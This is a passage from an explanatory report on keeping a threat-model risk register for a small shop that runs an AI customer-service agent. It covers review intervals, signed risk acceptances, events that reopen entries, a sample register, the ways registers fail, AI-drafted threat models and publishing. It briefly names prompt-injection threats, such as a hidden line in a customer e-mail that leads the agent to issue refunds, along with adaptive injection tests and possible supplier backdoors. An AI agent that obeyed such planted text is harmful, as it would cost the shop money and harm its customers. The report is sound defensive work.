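The intervals also determine the workload. If 4 of the shop's forty entries are critical, 10 are high, 16 are medium and 10 are low, the team has to do 4 × 12 + 10 × 4 + 16 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 130 reviews a year. At 15 minutes each, that is about 33 hours.

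The US government is now moving away from deadlines based on one rating. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA cited AI, which increases the number of known flaws and leaves less time to fix them. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) bases time limits on the possible harm to agencies, whether an attacker could probably exploit the flaw, and whether data from the internet can reach it. The limits range from 12 hours to 192 days, and a company can meet them by reducing the harm before it has a complete fix, for example by switching off the shop's query tool. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

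FedRAMP's rules don't apply to the shop, but two details are still useful to it. A system counts as reachable if it processes data that came from the internet, even when it has no internet connection itself. The shop's order database is therefore reachable, because the agent could turn a line in a customer's e-mail into a query. FedRAMP also treats an out-of-date description of a control as a weakness that the company has to fix, so the recipient list that existed only in the shop's threat model would have counted as one.

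### Accepting a risk

An acceptance of T10 could read: "An attacker could obtain up to $3,000 in refunds overnight. I accept this because instant refunds matter to our customers and night staff would cost more. My acceptance ends on 30 June, or when anyone changes the refund limits." The head of operations signs and dates it.

The signature makes one person accountable. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* gives this as its reason for having a senior official decide whether a system's risk is acceptable. Without a signature, the company still accepts the risk by continuing to run the system, but nobody has made the decision.

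Recording the reason lets a later reader judge whether it still applies. If the shop hires night staff for its warehouse, half of the argument above no longer holds. "Low risk" would be a poor reason, because it repeats the rating. MAESTRO also recommends that the acceptance list any controls that partly make up for the missing one.

An expiry date is more controversial. CMS requires a review at least once a year. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* quotes NIST guidance under which an official can replace the end date of a system's authorisation with a fixed review frequency. If the team forgets a review, the acceptance continues, but if it forgets an expiry date, the acceptance ends and the entry reopens. Review dates may suit an organisation with hundreds of acceptances and staff to monitor them, since mass expiry would tempt managers to renew everything unread. The shop has few acceptances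 and no one assigned to monitor them, so expiry dates are safer.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a company to classify a flaw as accepted and explain why if it hasn't fully dealt with the flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or doesn't intend to. This is more honest than leaving the flaw "in progress" for years. But the company doesn't have to report who accepted the risk, so the shop should adopt the deadline and also require that person's signature.

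### Events that reopen an entry

MAESTRO lists events that should prompt an update, such as new agents, tools or integrations, new regulations, and security incidents or near misses. A new model version isn't on that list, although the form in *Templates* mentions updates from vendors. AI systems need a more specific list:

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every result that depends on the model's behaviour | Error rates, resistance to prompt injection, the supplier exclusion |
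| Changed prompt | Defences that rely on instructions | The same behaviour tests |
| New tool or data source | The lists of rights and sources, and exclusions from when the agent could do less | Effective rights, dangerous combinations, who can write to the source |
| Wider autonomy | Ratings that counted on an employee's approval | The largest possible loss and who may own it |
| Supplier's new terms | Promises about storage, training and liability | Transferred risks, and the data the shop sends |

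Wider autonomy is easy to overlook because it may come from changing only one number. If the shop raises the maximum refund the agent can issue without approval from $50 to $200, and keeps the limit of ten refunds an hour, the possible loss in a six-hour night rises from $3,000 to $12,000.

Incidents at other companies can also be triggers. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest asking after a prominent attack, "Could this kind of attack work against us?" They also suggest updating a threat model when users turn out to lack the skill the design relies on. At the shop, this would apply if employees approved planted false refunds.

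Some triggers require repeating only part of the analysis. Under MAESTRO, the team returns to the architecture phase when a component is added, but a change to a control's code only requires checking that code again.

### Connecting the register to code and tickets

Someone has to notice a trigger event for it to have any effect. Programmers already record every change to their code in a version control system, and MAESTRO recommends keeping the threat model there too. The shop could connect them like this:

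1. **Store the register as a text file next to the code.** Every edit then has a date and an author.
2. **List the files and settings each entry depends on.** The entry for the refund cap lists the refund service's code and the setting that holds the cap.
3. **Check each proposed change against those lists.** If a programmer edits the refund service, an automatic check names the affected entries and holds the change until someone has repeated the test or reopened the entry.
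4. **Compare everything outside the code once a day.** A small program saves the model version, the agent's tools and the accounts' permissions, and reports any difference from the day before.
5. **Give one person the supplier's notices to read.** A program can detect that the terms have changed, but a person has to work out what the change means.

Each next action gets a ticket in the issue tracker, the list of tasks that the programmers work from. Closing the ticket only moves the entry to "awaiting a check", because when a programmer finishes the recipient check, for example, nobody has yet tried to get past it.

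Creating a ticket for every threat would be excessive. A participant in a Dutch interview study imagined a tool automatically opening ten thousand tickets. Reading them at one minute each would take about four working weeks.

### The shop's register

The table shows seven of the shop's entries as of 1 February, one of each kind. Most affect threats from earlier in the analysis: large refunds caused by a hidden line in an e-mail (T4), a misplaced decimal point (T7) or stolen credentials (T9), fake payment requests to customers (T11), and a deleted customer table (T12). The owner column gives only roles, to save space.

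| ID and kind | Statement | Threats | Impact; confidence | Evidence | Risk owner | Next action and due date | Trigger events | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Unconfirmed assumption | The refund service itself rejects any refund above $500 | T4, T7, T9 | High; medium | An engineer read the code | Head of operations | Engineer sends test requests, 5 February | Change to the service, its settings or who can edit them | Open; refund tool off |
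| R2 Scope decision | The team does not analyse how the supplier trains, hosts and secures the model | Backdoors, leaks at the supplier | High; low | Contract and supplier's answers | Head of operations | Review, 1 December | New model version, tool or supplier's terms | Accepted until 1 December |
| R3 Unknown data source | Nobody knows who writes the files in the import folder | T4, T11 | High; low | None | Managing director, because the loss could reach $60,000 | Engineer finds the machine that sends the files, 12 February | Someone reconnects the folder | Open; folder disconnected |
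| R4 Critical tool right | The shared account lets the agent change or delete any table | T12 | Critical; high | Administrator's list of permissions | Head of operations | Owner decides on the delivery-date tool, 3 February | New program, table or permission | Open; queries off |
| R5 Missing control | The e-mail tool does not check recipients | T11 | High; high | "TODO" comment in the code | Head of operations | Developer writes the check, 9 February | Change to the e-mail tool or the list | Open; staff send drafts |
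| R6 Missing telemetry | Staff cannot trace most refunds to a conversation | T4, T7, T9 | High; high | Planted refunds | Head of operations | Developer logs every tool call, 26 February | New tool, or a planted event missing from the log | Open |
| R7 Unclear ownership | The shared account has no permanent owner | T12, logins by a former developer | High; high | Its creator left two years ago | Head of operations | Administrator moves the agent to its own account, 16 February | Change of staff, or a new user of the account | Open; temporary owner until 30 April |

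R2 is the only entry without urgent work and the one the team is most likely to forget. R4 and R7 concern the same account but need different fixes, so merging them could hide one. If the shop removed the agent's access, R4 would close, but the warehouse program would still use an account that nobody is permanently responsible for.

### Two entries and a new model version

Suppose the engineer tests the refund cap on 5 February and both requests get the right response, so R1 is confirmed. On 1 May, the supplier announces that a new model version will replace the shop's current one at the end of the month.

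R1 stays confirmed. A cap in ordinary code doesn't depend on which model sends the request, so a new model version isn't one of its triggers. The engineer repeats the test anyway, because it is automatic and takes seconds. He also adds a few cases, since the new model might write amounts in a form the old one never used, such as "500 USD" or 50000 cents.

R2 reopens on the day of the announcement, seven months before its expiry date. The team sends the supplier the same questions as before. The supplier still won't say what data the model was trained on, and it will now keep customers' messages for 60 days instead of 30. The longer period matters less because the shop removes names and addresses before it sends anything.

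The team also has to test the new version's behaviour. A newer model may be safer, as Anthropic's was in its coding test, but it won't necessarily be safer on the shop's own tasks. The engineer replays 500 saved conversations with the tools disconnected and finds no wrongly promised refund. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 12 conversations a day. Replaying 6,000 conversations without finding one would lower that upper limit to one a day, provided someone would recognise a wrong promise. The engineer then repeats the adaptive prompt-injection tests.

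The head of operations reads the results and signs a new acceptance with a new expiry date. If the team hasn't finished by the end of May, employees check the agent's replies before sending them until the team finishes.

If the supplier had not announced the change, the daily comparison would have caught it only if the version number had also changed. To guard against a supplier altering the model under the same name, the shop can repeat a small set of behaviour tests every week, though these would reveal only large changes.

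### How registers fail

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on what happens after a threat-modelling session. It draws on interviews with 13 security specialists from seven large organisations, held between August 2022 and February 2023. Follow-up was mostly ad hoc and left to the development team, though security staff pursued some severe issues. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that a threat model needs periodic reassessment, but most models were one-time efforts. None of the organisations automatically triggered a reassessment when the code changed, mostly because they lacked suitable tools.

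Participants said that developers had too much else to do, product owners had other priorities, and managers followed up inconsistently or couldn't interpret the reports. They didn't blame a lack of interest. One participant warned against assuming that another team would take care of an issue. Penetration tests often found unresolved issues again.

The study is small and predates most AI agents. All the organisations already practised threat modelling, and most participants advocated it, so follow-up elsewhere may well be worse.

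Its findings also weigh against a register with ten fields. Participants valued the discussion more than the document and feared that compulsory paperwork would become box-ticking. One expected that under compliance requirements, people would "just not write stuff down anymore". This objection is serious because a register can't track a risk that nobody reports. The shop can reduce the burden by letting anyone open an entry with only a statement and having the team complete the other fields if the impact is high.

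A register that people do use can still become misleading. Managers may renew acceptances without rereading them. Someone may also close an entry by rewording it. If R1 had failed its test, for example, a developer could go back to the vaguer statement "Refunds are capped at $500" and mark it confirmed. Version control preserves the old wording, but someone has to check it. Registers can also grow until nobody reads them, so both CMS and FedRAMP provide for combining related weaknesses.

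A few measures can reveal these problems:

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Age of the oldest open entry at each rating | Work that has stalled |
| Acceptances without an expiry date, or past it | Acceptances that never lapse |
| Closed entries without a test result, signature or contract | Entries closed by rewording |
| Share of entries without a current, named owner | Risks nobody will act on |
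| Share of due reviews that took place | More entries than people can read |
| Controls planned, built and tested | Protection that exists only on paper |

The average age of open entries is less useful because it falls when a team adds new ones. If ten entries are 300 days old and the team adds 30 that are 10 days old, the average drops from 300 days to 82.5, although the team hasn't closed any. Counting closed entries is worse because a team can raise the count just by rewording entries.

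*Templates* puts the numbers of planned and implemented controls in its one-page summary for managers. For T4, T10, T11 and T12, the shop's original table listed six different controls, of which three existed and one had passed a test. A manager can understand these counts without knowing what prompt injection is.

### Threat models drafted by AI

AI tools make filling a register much faster. *Auspex* (2025) describes a tool that drafts a threat model in minutes, using prompts that include experts' working methods.

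These drafts can be thorough. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' own AI-based tool, ThreMoLIA, with Microsoft's rule-based one on two practice applications that contain 70 known flaws. ThreMoLIA, using GPT-5, described 65 of the flaws or the conditions behind them, and Microsoft's tool described 39. ThreMoLIA found all ten flaws in one application's AI customer-support feature, while Microsoft's tool found none of them.

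The total of 65 comes from merging two set-ups that used different amounts of documentation. The best total without merging was 61, and with only a data-flow diagram it was 53. The comparison didn't count irrelevant threats, which matter to a team with one engineer. The model may have seen the applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

*ThreatForest* (2026) presents another drafting tool and acknowledges that its models can invent threats that don't apply to the system. A panel of language models graded the tool's output, and a judge from a different model family agreed with the panel to within one level on 97.6% of ratings. The panel and the judge could still miss the same errors, so human experts do the final review.

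Results with smaller and more specialised models are less encouraging. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not by enough for reliable threat modelling, and training on security or telecommunications text didn't consistently help. Newer models would probably score higher on all these tests.

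A better model still couldn't tell from a design document which controls exist. Given the shop's documents, it would have reported that the e-mail tool checks recipients. An AI tool with access to the code might have found the "TODO" comment, so it makes sense to use one for checking as well as drafting. But someone still has to approve the exclusions, accept the losses and pay for the fixes, and those steps stalled in the Dutch organisations.

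The shop should enter AI-written threats as drafts until a person confirms that they apply. CMS has a draft state for new weaknesses, which ends automatically after 30 days. *Templates* requires a qualified security professional to review an AI-generated threat model before anyone bases risk decisions on it.

### Publishing the threat model

The shop would know far more about R2 if its supplier published a threat model. Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that technology companies should publish theirs, so that customers can see which threats the designers anticipated, how the product deals with them and what remains for the customer to handle. Today, each customer has to work this out from outside or trust the company. Publication can also bring corrections from outsiders. Precedents include the threat models for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software, and for the COVID exposure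 notifications designed by Apple and Google. Kohnfelder and Shostack make their case in a position paper and leave measuring the benefits to future research.

They also expect the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to force public disclosure in late 2027, because manufacturers will have to include a risk assessment in their technical documentation. That overstates the effect, since manufacturers have to keep this documentation for the authorities but don't have to publish it.

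Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that if publishing a threat model would help an attacker, the product probably has a real weakness that the company should fix instead of hiding. They add that determined attackers map a system themselves without a published threat model, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's secret nuclear facility at Natanz showed.

This reply works well for finished controls, since an attacker gains little from learning that the refund service enforces a tested cap. It works less well for open risks, because they take time to fix and prompt injection has no complete fix. A thief who read the shop's register on 1 February would have learned that the e-mail tool doesn't check recipients and that staff can't trace most refunds. Kohnfelder and Shostack themselves warn that publishing an insufficient protection can make it easier to exploit. They also warn against leaving out a real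 threat that nobody has dealt with, because the omission is itself a hint.

The shop can avoid this dilemma by waiting to publish until it has closed the entries that block release. It can then publish the threats, the tested controls and the risks customers should know about, such as the agent misquoting a returns rule. The register, which contains employees' names, links to tickets and unfinished work, stays internal. A supplier that isn't ready to publish could show its threat model to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this better than nothing, although it loses wide public review and a buyer who is still comparing products may not see it.
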